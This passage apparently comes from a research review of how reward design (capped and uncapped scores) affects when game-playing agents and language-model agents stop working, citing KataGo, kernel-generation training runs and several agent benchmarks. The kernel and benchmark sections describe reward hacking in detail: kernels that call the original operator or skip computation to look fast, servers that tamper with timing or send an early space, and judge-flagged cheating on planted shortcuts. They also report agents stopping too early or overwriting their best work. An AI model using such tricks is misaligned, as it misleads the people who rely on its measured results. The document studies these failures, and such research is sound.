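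Rewarding the margin directly can instead make a program lose more games. Suppose one move has a 90 per cent chance of winning by 0.5 points and otherwise loses by 0.5, for an average margin of 0.4. Another has a 20 per cent chance of winning by 50 points and otherwise loses by 10, for an average of 2. A program that maximizes the margin picks the second move and loses four games out of five. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* argues that using the score difference as the reward would make a program weaker for this reason. It proposes adding a variable bonus to the score, so that the program still maximizes its chance of winning but adapts to how far it is ahead or behind.

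### How KataGo values the margin

KataGo, an open-source Go program, adds a limited reward for the margin. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defines the utility of a game that ends with score difference x as the sum of two terms:

u_win(x) = sign(x)

u_score(x) = c · f((x − x₀) / b), with f(z) = (2/π) arctan(z)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board and c sets how much the score matters. Wu started with c = 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after the first two days of a 19-day training run. The function f lies between −1 and 1, so with c = 0.4 the score term stays between −0.4 and 0.4. Any win is therefore worth more than 0.6, and any loss less than −0.6.

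The value x₀ is the final score that KataGo's network predicts at the start of each search. During a search, KataGo simulates possible continuations, guided by the network, and looks for the move with the highest total utility. The table shows the score term on a full-sized board with c = 0.4.

| Points above x₀ | Score term | Value of one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0134 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.0105 |
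| 19 | 0.200 | 0.0067 |
| 40 | 0.287 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.352 | 0.0005 |

The term saturates, meaning that each further point adds less. Wu designed it this way so that KataGo would improve the score in simple and likely ways near x₀, without giving up much for a small chance of a huge gain or to avoid a small chance of a huge loss. In the earlier example, with x₀ at 0, the safe move has a total utility of about 0.81 and the gamble about −0.64, so KataGo would choose the safe move.

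Because a win is worth 2 more than a loss, the formula makes one extra point of margin near x₀ worth about as much as 0.7 percentage points of winning probability. Even an unlimited margin above the expected score is worth no more than 20 percentage points.

KataGo's score term has a cap, but extra points stay valuable when the program is far ahead, because it resets the term's zero point, x₀, to its predicted score before every search. With a predicted lead of 40 points, another point would be worth 0.0025 if x₀ were still 0. With x₀ reset to 40, the next point is worth 0.0134 again, more than five times as much. As with GRPO, a limited reward can keep rewarding small improvements, because the zero point moves up with the agent's performance.

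The main change in play is that KataGo has an incentive to keep fighting for points after the winner is clear, while a win-only program gains almost nothing from them. Wu added the score term to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. When a win-only program gives a large handicap, its estimated chance of winning can be close to zero whatever it plays, so that estimate is a poor guide to the best move, but the score still distinguishes good moves from bad ones.

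KataGo also plays its training games to the end instead of resigning. Wu notes that it still learns from the final moves, because the score gives a useful signal even after one side has effectively won. To limit the computing used on these moves, KataGo searches less and keeps fewer positions for training once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5 per cent for five turns. When that chance is close to zero, it keeps only a tenth of them. The reward still gives credit for the extra points, so the limit comes from Wu's training schedule.

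The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because KataGo differs from AlphaGo in many other ways, including its network, the range of board sizes it trains on, and its training to predict the score and who will own each point of the board. Where Wu defines the score term, he explains its purpose but doesn't compare winning margins with and without it. A cleaner test would train one copy of KataGo with c = 0.4 and another with c = 0, then compare their margins against the same opponents. Both rewards would still be capped, and the second would depend only on winning or losing, so the test would not show what an uncapped reward does.

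### Which hypotheses survive

None of these agents could choose to stop and submit its work, and none worked for a user who would have been satisfied with a lower score. The Atari agents faced no penalty for playing on, except that later rewards were discounted. The researchers who let an agent play Montezuma's Revenge for 58 hours wanted to see how high the score would go, just as human record-holders play for hours to get theirs. The boat in CoastRunners did go against what its designers wanted, but it did so by pursuing the wrong goal, and it would have been just as wrong if it had stopped after one lap of the lagoon.

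Of the four hypotheses about how uncapped rewards affect stopping, the hypothesis that they improve skill without changing stopping best fits the Atari results. Rainbow-IQN played Asteroids indefinitely because it had learned not to die, which Rainbow had not learned from the same reward. These results don't rule out a habit of continuing, since an agent with that habit would have kept playing in the same way.

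A general habit of pushing a metric would have to appear in tasks the agent hadn't trained on, and most of these agents learned a single game. RTC-2B is better suited to testing for one because it learned hundreds of games. Researchers could give it an unfamiliar game with a quit button and a small penalty for every minute of play, then compare it with a copy trained on capped scores.

Games provide little support for the hypothesis that agents push a metric only when they can see it. Montezuma's Revenge shows the score on the screen, and the trained networks kept playing at scores far higher than any in the routes they had learned from. The displayed score may have made no difference to them. A language model might respond differently, since it can recognize that a number is a score and that higher is better.

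Some agents did stop too early, but not on uncapped scores. In Pitfall, most actions that lose points come long before any that earn them, and Ecoffet and colleagues describe earlier agents that stood still or moved back and forth near the start. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents in Tennis learned not to serve. Doing nothing was the best policy these unskilled agents had found. An agent on an uncapped score could learn the same thing if its early attempts lost more points than they gained, so these results don't rule out this hypothesis either.

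## Language models trained on engineering and discovery scores

Some language models trained on engineering scores can submit their work and stop, which none of the game-playing agents could do. People also use language models for many kinds of work, so a habit learned by raising a score could appear in tasks where nobody wanted the highest possible score. The rewards in published training runs range from raw inverse runtime, which has no maximum, to a few medal thresholds.

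### From a kernel to a reward

GPU kernels make a good example because software can check both whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs. A training run repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. The software gives the model a slow reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and asks for a faster version.
2. The model reasons in text and writes a kernel.
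3. The software runs both programs on the same inputs. If the kernel crashes or its output differs too much from the reference output, the reward is 0.
4. If the kernel is correct, the software measures how long it takes.
5. A formula turns the time into a reward.
6. The training algorithm compares this reward with those of other rollouts on the same program and updates the network.

In some training runs, the software shows the model the error message or timing and prompts it for a better version, so steps 2 to 5 repeat within one rollout.

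In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) accepted a kernel if its output stayed within 0.001 of the reference, and took the median of 100 timed runs. They kept only problems where the reference takes between a millisecond and a second, because measurement noise and kernel launch overhead dominate timings below a millisecond.

The checks also have to catch kernels that earn the reward without doing the required computation. Tehrani and colleagues list six such tricks. In one, the model calls the original slow operator and passes the result through a kernel that only copies it. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a model that defined a kernel but never ran it, and made the program look fast by skipping the real computation in the mode the test used. When they trained without a check for such tricks, the model stopped improving after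 about 50 steps.

### Looking for a single best result

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' TTT-Discover is the clearest case of training on an uncapped score. Its kernel, biology and mathematics problems use the inverse runtimes, inverse errors and bounds already described, and its programming contests use the contest's own score. A solution that breaks the rules, such as a contest program that takes longer than two seconds, earns 0.

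Each of the 50 training steps has 512 rollouts, in eight groups of 64. The software picks a starting solution for each group from an archive of up to 1,000 earlier ones. It favours solutions that scored well or led to better ones, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. Each rollout then writes one new solution. A whole run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which discourages risky attempts to beat a record. If the record kernel takes 2,000 microseconds, a rollout can resubmit it and earn 1/2,000, or try for 1,900 microseconds and earn 1/1,900 if the attempt works and 0 if it breaks. The attempt raises the average reward only if it works more than 95 per cent of the time. Someone who wants a new record would accept a much lower success rate, because one success is enough.

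TTT-Discover therefore maximizes a different quantity, the entropic objective:

J = log E[e^(βR)]

R is the reward, E is the average over rollouts, and β controls how much the highest rewards count. When β is close to zero, maximizing J is nearly the same as maximizing the average reward. As β grows, J depends increasingly on the best result. Suppose a safe approach always earns 5, and a risky one earns 20 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The safe approach has the higher average, 5 against 2, but with β = 0.5 its J is 2.5 and the risky approach's is 7.7, so training favours the risky one.

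Because gains shrink during a run, a large fixed β makes training unstable early on, while a small one gives almost no signal later. The software therefore sets β separately for each group, raising it until the weights e^(βr), scaled to add up to 1, have a KL divergence of ln 2 from equal weights. In a group of 64, that is as concentrated as sharing all the weight equally among 32 rollouts. A rollout's advantage is its e^(βr) divided by the average e^(βr) of the others, minus 1, before a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

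The table compares this with GRPO, the group-normalized method, for a group of four.

| Score | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.34 | −0.97 |
| 2 | −0.45 | −0.87 |
| 3 | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 8.87 |

In such a small group, TTT-Discover discourages even the second-best rollout and puts nearly all its emphasis on the best. As in CURIO, tuning β cancels the scale of the scores, so the incentive to improve does not weaken as the gains get smaller.

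### What the record runs achieved

Besides the records for Erdős's constant and the kernel on Nvidia's H100 chip, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report these results:

| Problem | Best earlier result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Same kernel on Nvidia's A100 chip, microseconds, lower is better | 4,531 | 2,198 |
| First autocorrelation problem, lower is better | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation problem, higher is better | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
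| Decoding kernel on an AMD chip, microseconds, lower is better | 1,654 | 1,669 |
| Fishing-net contest, higher is better | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Production-planning contest, higher is better | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 |

The largest gain was on the A100, although the reward timed kernels only on the H100. The decoding kernel figures come from one of three machines, and TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry on any of the three.

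In the fishing-net contest, entrants write a program that draws a net on a map to catch as many target points as possible while avoiding penalty points. The best human entry scored 566,997. TTT-Discover started from a program based on another AI system's entry, which scored 550,647 and would have placed fifth, and ended at 567,062. That is about 3 per cent above the starting point but only 65 points, or 0.01 per cent, above the best human entry. As in the cactus contest, such a small margin affects the ranking but makes hardly any difference to the task itself.

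Reviewers raised two doubts about quality. The organizers of the kernel contest noted that the H100 kernel stores intermediate values in 16-bit numbers, which the contest's tolerances allow but which could cause numerical problems in full workloads. The reward gave credit for speed and none for spare precision, so the model had an incentive to use up the tolerance. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the biology result, cautioned that better benchmark scores may not bring new biological insight. The winning program includes steps that directly optimize the benchmark's metric. Neither review showed that quality fell, so these doubts point to a risk of over-optimization, not a measured case of it.

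The uncapped reward explains little of the success. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method and recorded the best H100 kernel from each version, always with inverse runtime as the reward:

| Version | Best runtime in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Fixed β | 1,484 |
| Average reward instead of the entropic objective | 1,986 |
| No training, but reuse of earlier solutions | 2,061 |
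| Average reward, no reuse | 5,329 |
| No training, no reuse | 5,352 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the uncapped score barely beat 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model. Reusing earlier solutions made the largest difference. Each result appears to come from a single run, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might help the weaker versions. On Erdős's constant, 25,600 attempts by the untrained model beat the previous record of 0.380924 with a bound of 0.380906.

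The only stopping decision a model makes in a TTT-Discover rollout is when to finish reasoning and write its answer. If the prompt and reasoning together reach 26,000 tokens (word fragments), the software inserts a sentence telling the model that it is out of thinking tokens and must answer. Training might therefore teach a model to reason for longer, but it can hardly teach a habit of running one more experiment, because the model never chooses whether to start another attempt.

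### Speed rewards with a limit

Liu and colleagues trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write kernels over three turns. Each turn earns

R = C × (1 + min(speedup, 3) + PR)

C is 1 for a correct kernel and 0 otherwise. The speedup is the reference program's runtime divided by the kernel's. PR is the fraction of GPU time that the program spends in the model's own kernels. The reward for each turn is at most 5.

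The model's return is the sum of its rewards over all turns, so it earns credit for every fast kernel, not only the final one. Leaving PR aside, speedups of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 over three turns earn 7.5 in total, while 1, 1 and 2 earn 7. A user who keeps only the last kernel would prefer the second rollout.

Liu and colleagues set the limit of 3 so that a timing glitch could not produce an enormous reward. They also observe that current models rarely achieve larger speedups. On the second level of KernelBench, which tests how well models speed up PyTorch programs, only 2.1 per cent of the 14-billion-parameter model's kernels ran at least twice as fast as the reference. For almost every attempt, the reward therefore rises linearly with speed, as an uncapped reward would.

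Liu and colleagues observed the opposite of metric pushing, which they call lazy optimization. The share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference kept rising during training, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The model had learned to rewrite a trivial part of a program and leave the rest unchanged. In one case, the kernel it wrote accounted for 0.014 per cent of the GPU time.

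The reward formula makes this sensible. Leaving PR aside again, a broken kernel earns nothing, a correct one that matches the reference earns 2, and a correct one that is 1.5 times as fast earns 2.5. A model that can reliably match the reference should therefore try for the faster kernel only if its attempt would be correct more than 80 per cent of the time. Removing the limit of 3 would not change that calculation. This is the clearest support so far for the hypothesis that training on a score can produce agents that settle too early.

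Liu and colleagues traced the problem to what the reward measured, so they added the PR term. They also discarded every training sample whose kernels took less than 30 per cent of the GPU time. Together, these changes substantially raised the share of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast.

Their advantage calculation also treats small gains differently from TTT-Discover's. It subtracts the average return of the other rollouts in the group but does not divide by the spread, so the incentive to keep improving weakens as gains shrink, even far below the limit of 3.

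Tehrani and colleagues, who trained GPT-5 with software from the company Makora, use a smoother limit. A correct kernel earns

σ(1 + speedup − δ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and δ = 1.8

The function σ rises from 0 towards 1 and flattens at both ends, so a faster kernel always earns more, but further speedups eventually add less. The table compares the three rewards and omits PR from Dr. Kernel's.

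| Speedup | Inverse runtime, relative to the baseline | Dr. Kernel | Makora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.9999 |

Dr. Kernel measures speedup against ordinary PyTorch code, while Tehrani and colleagues compare with PyTorch's compiler, which is much harder to beat.

Makora's reward is steepest at a speedup of 0.8, just short of matching the compiler, and the results reflect this. Training raised the share of kernels that were correct on the first attempt from 43.7 to 77.0 per cent, but the share that beat the compiler rose only from 14.8 to 21.8 per cent. The geometric mean speedup rose from 0.73 to 0.81, so the typical kernel was still slower than the compiler's. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the modest gain in speed partly to the choice of δ and partly to the harder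 problems that the trained model solved. A larger δ would make the reward steepest at a higher speedup. Makora, not OpenAI, chose this reward, so it is not evidence of the rewards used in GPT-5's original training.

### A floor instead of a ceiling

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-kernel*, train one model to pick useful techniques from a library, write kernels with them, and turn successful attempts into new library entries. For writing kernels, its reward has the same three terms as in Dr. Kernel. The published formula uses the plain speedup without Dr. Kernel's limit of 3, but Fu and colleagues describe their set-up as following Dr. Kernel's, so the limit may still apply.

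A new library entry must lead to a minimum speedup to earn a reward, and the reward has no upper limit. The model retries the task with the entry in its prompt. The reward is the resulting speedup if that is at least 1.2 and at least 1.2 times the speedup from the first turn of the original attempt. For example, if the first turn reached a speedup of 2, an entry that leads to 2.3 earns nothing and one that leads to 2.5 earns 2.5.

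Fu and colleagues chose the 20 per cent minimum to exclude noise and trivial gains. It also works a little like a reasonable stopping point, because smaller gains earn nothing, but like a fixed cap, it doesn't account for the resources an attempt uses.

Other kernel-writing systems are harder to place on the scale from raw gains to thresholds. *Kevin* (2025), which Liu and colleagues followed in combining correctness with speedup, treats speed as a continuous goal, unlike passing unit tests. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes CUDA-L1, which gets detailed feedback from a language model acting as a judge. Its training signal therefore depends partly on the judge's assessment, which may expose it to the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found in learned scores.

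### Steps up to a gold medal

The machine-learning-engineering agents that Zhou and colleagues trained had a firmly capped reward. Their system, SandMLE, gives credit for the best level a rollout reaches:

| Achievement | Reward added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the required format | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A valid submission | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Above the median | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bronze | 0.2 | 0.7 |
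| Silver | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Gold | 0.1 | 1.0 |

One training task asks for a program that classifies road damage in blurred photographs. Silver requires a score of 0.55 and gold 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Improving from 0.56 to 0.67 earns no extra reward, reaching 0.68 adds 0.1 to the reward, and further improvement adds nothing.

The cap seems to have mattered less in training than one might expect. The average reward peaked near 0.67 for the largest model (30 billion parameters) and near 0.62 for the 14-billion-parameter model, both below the 0.7 given for a bronze medal. On many tasks, the models were therefore still short of gold, and the reward gave them as much incentive to improve as one with further steps above gold would have. An average can hide tasks where all four rollouts in a group reached gold, but training could have taught the models to stop at gold only on tasks where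 they reached it.

Zhou and colleagues compared the milestone reward with a sparse one that gave 0.1 for format and 0.9 for gold. They tested the trained models on 22 Kaggle contests:

| Model size, billions of parameters | Medals with milestones | Medals with the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 14 | 5 | 4 |
| 30 | 6 | 3 |

The sparse reward probably did worse because untrained models rarely reach gold, so most groups tied and gave no signal. The differences are only one to three contests, and the 14-billion-parameter model beat the median slightly more often with the sparse reward, in seven contests rather than six. Both rewards are capped at 1, so the experiment tests whether intermediate steps help, not whether a cap changes when agents stop. Testing the cap would require a third version trained on the raw score.

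Unlike the kernel writers, these agents decide when to submit, within a limit of 20 turns in training. The prompt includes a tool for grading their work and an instruction to keep refining until they are "satisfied". A rollout that wins gold on its fifth turn and submits gets the same reward as one that wins gold and then experiments until its twentieth. Slow code isn't penalized either. If a program runs past the 90-second limit, the software drops the whole rollout from the update, so the model learns nothing from it.

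### More turns than in training

Zhou and colleagues then gave one version of the 30-billion model more turns, with up to 24 hours of GPU time per contest. Its medal rate and its rate of beating the median rose until the limit reached 30 turns, 1.5 times the limit in training. Both rates fell at higher limits. The conversation had outgrown the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, so the software deleted old messages about failed code, and the agent often got stuck in repetitive loops.

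The loops look like a memory problem rather than metric pushing, because the score did not rise and an agent that can no longer see a failed experiment may well run it again. But the agent could have submitted at any point, so looping was also a failure to stop. Zhou and colleagues varied the turn limit only for a trained model, so it is unclear whether training made the loops more or less likely.

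In many long runs, the kernel-writing models also found a fast kernel and then replaced it with a slower or broken one. Liu and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter model extra turns on the second level of KernelBench. The last kernel was at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference in 31.6 per cent of cases, while the best kernel from the whole run was that fast in 47.8 per cent. Fu and colleagues report a larger gap for their 14-billion-parameter model, 31.0 per cent against 63.2. In Dr. Kernel's runs, the prompt even included the four best earlier kernels, so the model could have resubmitted the best one.

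This is weak evidence about stopping, because the researchers fixed the number of turns and the models could not end a run early. Choosing the best of many noisy timings also makes the result look better than it is. Software can easily save the best version, so continuing mainly uses extra computing time rather than reducing quality. Still, the gap suggests that training on every turn's reward did not teach the models to recognize when they had their best answer.

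### When the trained models stop

The five systems differ in what happens at the top of the reward and in who ends the work.

| System | Highest reward | Effect of a very small gain | What ends a rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover | None in the formula | A full-sized advantage | The model finishes its answer or runs out of tokens |
| Dr. Kernel | 5 per turn | A small advantage | The third turn at the latest |
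| daVinci-kernel, writing kernels | 5 per turn, or none if the limit is gone | A small advantage | A limit on turns |
| Makora's GPT-5 | 1, which no speedup quite reaches | A slight rise in reward | The model finishes its answer |
| SandMLE | 1, for gold | Nothing, unless it crosses a threshold | The model submits, or the twentieth turn |

CURIO, which builds on TTT-Discover and mostly uses raw scores or their inverses, belongs in the first row. None of these rewards penalizes the use of time or computing. A program that exceeds a time limit may earn nothing, but within the limit, reaching a result quickly earns no more than reaching it slowly.

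The only agents in this group with a real choice about running another experiment had the most firmly capped reward. The only clearly uncapped reward was used to train a model that wrote a single answer at a time. No study in the group combines an uncapped score with an agent that decides when it has done enough, which is the combination needed to test whether uncapped rewards train agents to keep pushing a metric.

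None of these experiments tested whether training changes when a model stops, either on the training tasks or on others. The researchers measured records, speedups and medals, which they wanted to improve. Zhou and colleagues also tested their agents on 62 Kaggle contests not used in training, with a limit of 15 steps. Training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average score against human entrants from 29.1 to 38.6. Some of what the model learned clearly carried over, but the gain could come from better engineering, a greater tendency to use all 15 steps, or both.

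Much of the missing evidence should be easy to collect. For each rollout, Zhou and colleagues could count the turns between the agent's last score improvement and its submission. If that number grew between the first and last training steps, the agents would be learning to continue after progress had ended. Separating out the rollouts that had already reached gold would show whether the cap made any difference, since those agents could earn no more reward. The same count on the unfamiliar contests would show whether the change carried over.

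## How current agents behave when given an open-ended metric

Several benchmarks now score released agents on an open-ended metric, and some let the agents decide when to stop. These benchmarks can show whether current agents keep pushing a metric, but not directly whether uncapped rewards are the cause. The evidence about causes comes from experiments that changed the prompt or scaffold while keeping the model the same, and from comparisons of models with different training.

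### Two hours to raise a speedup

*INFERENCEBENCH* gives an agent one H100 chip, a small language model called Mistral-7B and two hours to build a server that answers requests as fast as possible. The speedup score has no maximum. Each run has one of four goals: a short wait for the first word, fast writing after that, handling many requests at once, or a balance of all three. Fifteen agent configurations attempted each goal three times, for a total of 180 runs. A speedup counts only if the server keeps at least 95 per cent of the original model's accuracy on test questions and a judge model finds no cheating. Otherwise the run scores 1, the same as the unoptimized baseline.

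Most agents explored very little, although the prompt and the scaffold both pushed them to use the full two hours. In 169 of the 180 runs, they ended up with vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. About 31 per cent of runs tried no non-default vLLM settings, 61 per cent tried one set, and only 8 per cent tried more. Agents left the settings unchanged in 81 per cent of server restarts, so they were usually recovering from a crash, not testing an idea.

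The agents knew of techniques they could try but rarely tested them. They mentioned quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, in 96 per cent of runs, and speculation, where the server guesses several words ahead and then checks them, in 84 per cent.

One Claude Opus 4.5 run had a working server after 28 minutes. The agent tried two small changes, and a restart ran out of memory. It then decided that further changes might break the server and stopped optimizing. The scaffold kept the run going for the full two hours, so the agent spent roughly the last 90 minutes checking that the server was ready and repeating its plan.

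The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 8.08, while the automated search over vLLM's settings scored 11.53 and even settings picked at random reached 10.20. Sonnet passed the checks in all 12 runs, so failed runs don't explain its lower score. On the goal of handling many requests at once, every agent configuration averaged less than vLLM with its default settings. The search programs kept trying new settings until time ran out. The agents had been told to do the same but mostly didn't.

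High spending does not show that an agent is persisting productively. Twelve runs of Claude Opus 4.7 cost $1,645 in total and averaged a 2.25x speedup, while twelve runs of Sonnet 4.6 cost $251.

### Losing the best result

Some agents found a fast server but didn't keep it. When the researchers scored each run by the best valid server it had measured at any point, instead of the one running at the end, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 3.89 to 7.77 and GPT-5.5's from 4.22 to 6.81. Choosing the best of several noisy timings inflates the higher scores somewhat. The score of GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, hardly changed, because it usually kept the servers that worked.

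In one run, Opus 4.6 changed two settings at once without measuring the effect of either, and its last restart left a server that nobody could reach. By the cost standard, that last change did harm, since the user would have been better off if the agent had stopped earlier. But the prompt had told it to continue, and it could have done so safely by restoring its best version before finishing, so the failure came from carelessness as much as from persistence.

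Extra time brought little benefit after two hours. The researchers gave three Claude models one, two, four and eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 2.42, 3.37, 3.31 and 3.24, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the same pattern. The researchers attribute the slight decline partly to more failed runs, including some that the judge flagged for reward hacking. With only three runs per goal, the results are better evidence of a plateau after two hours than of a real decline.

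A more detailed prompt helped much more than extra time did. It told agents to measure a baseline first, change one thing per experiment, log each result, and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. With it, Claude Opus 4.7 passed the checks in 11 of 12 runs, up from 5, and its average speedup rose from 2.25 to 8.61. GPT-5.4's average speedup rose only from 5.08 to 5.51. Since the models, scaffold and unlimited score had not changed, much of Opus 4.7's trouble came from how it organized its work.

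Agents lost much less in the tests by Cole and colleagues. On average, an agent's final version scored less than 2 points below its best submission, on a scale from 0 to 100. The software in these engineering tasks saves every version an agent submits and grades the last one. The saved versions probably helped, because a late mistake could not destroy earlier work, but the models were also newer than most of those in *INFERENCEBENCH*.

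### One more hour on finished work

Cole and colleagues also tested what agents do with finished work. They took 192 submissions by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on two tasks. The tasks were to design cheap concrete buildings that meet a building code and to arrange a program's functions so that the program touches fewer pages of memory when it starts. They gave the files from each submission to a new run of the same model, with a prompt saying that it had one more hour to improve them.

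The agents returned the submission unchanged in only 5 of the 192 runs. They improved it in 54 per cent of runs and made it worse in 25 per cent. The hour of work added half a point on average (95 per cent confidence interval −1 to +2). Working that long for so small a gain looks like metric pushing, although the prompt had asked for it.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a prompt that told agents to compare every change with the original and to resubmit the original if nothing was better. Agents did so in 34 of 192 runs, about seven times as often as before, and the average score was no different. Agents are therefore more likely to leave finished work alone when the prompt says that is acceptable.

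The memory task also shows that an agent can keep working after reaching the cap on a visible score. Agents could score their work on example cases, where the maximum score is 1, and every submission by Sol had already reached it. When the prompt simply offered another hour, Sol still changed its submission in all 48 runs, and its score on the hidden cases used for grading rose by about 3 points. Sol might have been trying to improve the uncapped measure behind the score, the share of memory pages saved, or it might have been doing what the prompt asked.

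Opus lost about 5 points on the same task, although its score on the example cases stayed flat. Across both models, 34 runs on this task under the prompt that simply offered another hour ended with a lower hidden score than they started with. In 28 of them, the uncapped score on the example cases had held steady or risen, so the agents had no sign that they were making the work worse.

### Deciding when to stop

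Cole and colleagues ran six models at eight time limits, from 1/128 of each task's full limit up to the full limit. The full limits ranged from 4 to 18 hours. The table shows the share of the limit that each model used. Some figures exceed 100 per cent because the software checked the clock only between an agent's steps.

| Model | Time used at 1/128 of the limit | Time used at 1/8 | Time used at the full limit | Points gained from the last doubling |
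|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% | 85% | 86% | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% | 70% | 75% | 10.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 106% | 100% | 95% | 5.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 106% | 100% | 95% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 103% | 86% | 74% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92% | 74% | 56% | 2.8 |

The two GPT models worked for nearly the full time allowed at every limit. The two Claude models usually stopped on their own, but they gained more from the last doubling of the limit. If the agents weighed gains against the extra time needed, the models that gained more from extra time would work longer.

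Those gains cost roughly $4 per point for Opus and $6.50 for Sol. A full-length run cost $75.70 in model use for Opus and $52.12 for Sol. The last doubling in length probably accounts for about half of each figure, because in a separate test on five of the tasks, two half-length runs cost about as much as one full-length run. The tasks don't specify what a point is worth.

The time limit in the prompt affected Opus even when it finished well before the limit. On a task to design a small electric aircraft, Opus scored 14.3 points higher when its prompt gave it eight hours instead of four, though 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With a four-hour limit, it stopped after a median of 1.1 hours. When the limit rose from eight hours to sixteen, its average working time rose from 2.5 hours to 8.9, and its score rose another 10.8 points. GLM-5.3 worked about 1.6 hours with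 either an eight-hour or a sixteen-hour limit, and its score stayed the same.

Whether Opus could still measure its progress also seems to have affected when it stopped. The aircraft task allows twelve simulated test flights. In all 144 runs with a limit of four or eight hours, Opus used every flight, then submitted a median of 15 to 20 minutes after the last one, often with hours left. In one run, it explained that further changes would be hard to check without test flights. With a sixteen-hour limit, it continued for a median of 2.6 hours after its last flight. Opus did not keep working as long as it could, but when it stopped followed the stated limit more closely than the value of the next gain.

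Agents also clearly stopped too early in some of these results. Opus earned more points on the aircraft when it had a longer limit, which shows that it had often quit while useful work remained. In a task on compressing a database's history of changes, Opus stopped about an hour early because it believed little was left to gain, but it had not tested its program on larger and less familiar data. Across all 14 models on the leaderboard, agents chose to submit with more than a tenth of the time left in 59 per cent of attempts.

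Cole and colleagues cite PaperBench, an earlier benchmark that asks agents to reproduce research papers. Most models in it often finished early. A scaffold that took away the option to stop raised the score of OpenAI's o1 but lowered that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Developers can also prompt agents to persist. In autoresearch, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent runs one machine-learning experiment after another, and its instructions tell it never to stop. Agents don't always follow such instructions. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) told agents to keep editing a program, scoring it and logging each attempt until their time ran out, but no scaffold enforced this. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 logged no experiments in 99 of 178 runs.

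When long runs in these benchmarks went wrong, the engineering agents tended to stall or break something that worked. In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's simulations, by contrast, models began to consume more and more of a resource after tens of steps. A model may be less likely to repeat its last move in tasks with files, tools and changing feedback than over a hundred nearly identical steps.

### Cheating on a visible score

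When a score has no upper limit, a measurement error or a cheat can inflate it enormously. In one *INFERENCEBENCH* run, GPT-5.3 Codex submitted a server that reported 118 million tokens per second, or 6.4 nanoseconds per token. The best agent averaged about 3.4 milliseconds per token on the same goal. The server had tampered with the timing instead of running the model faster. It still passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers out of 500 against a required 121.6. Its speedup over the baseline of 41 milliseconds per token would have been more than six million times, enough to outweigh every honest result in an average.

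In two other runs, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.2 independently found the same trick. When the goal was to shorten the wait for the first word, their servers sent a single space before reading the prompt. The measured wait fell below 3 milliseconds, compared with 840 milliseconds for the baseline. The real answer arrived later and was correct, so the accuracy check could not detect the trick.

The judge model flagged 11 of the 180 runs (6.1 per cent) for cheating. The researchers checked 50 runs by hand and found no false positives and one missed case, so the true rate may be slightly higher. They attribute the cheating partly to the unlimited score, but they did not test a capped version. The early-space trick would also have raised the score under a cap, unless the cap was low enough to reach without cheating.

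Prasad and colleagues found far more cheating with bounded scores. They gave seven agents three kinds of prediction task, each with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a visible test set and fails on a hidden one. In the first kind, each row of data belongs to a source, such as a user or a device, and each source has its own hidden offset:

y = βᵀx + b + noise

Here y is the number to predict, x is a list of 50 features, β is the pattern a legitimate model can learn, and b is the offset of that source, such as a device that always reads 5 units too high. The same devices appear in the training data and the visible test set, so an agent can average a device's training values and predict its test values almost exactly. The hidden test set contains only new devices, whose offsets nobody can predict. In the second kind of task, near-copies of the visible test rows appear in the training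 data with their answers. In the third, the answers are coin flips, so no legitimate method can do better than 50 per cent.

Each agent had 180 runs, and two judge models classified whether the final solution in each run was reward hacking. On average, they flagged 57.1 per cent of solutions. Rates for individual models ranged from 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5, whose rate was low partly because it did nothing in some runs. The two judges agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs, and a third judge, from a company whose models were not tested, gave a rate of 59.5 per cent.

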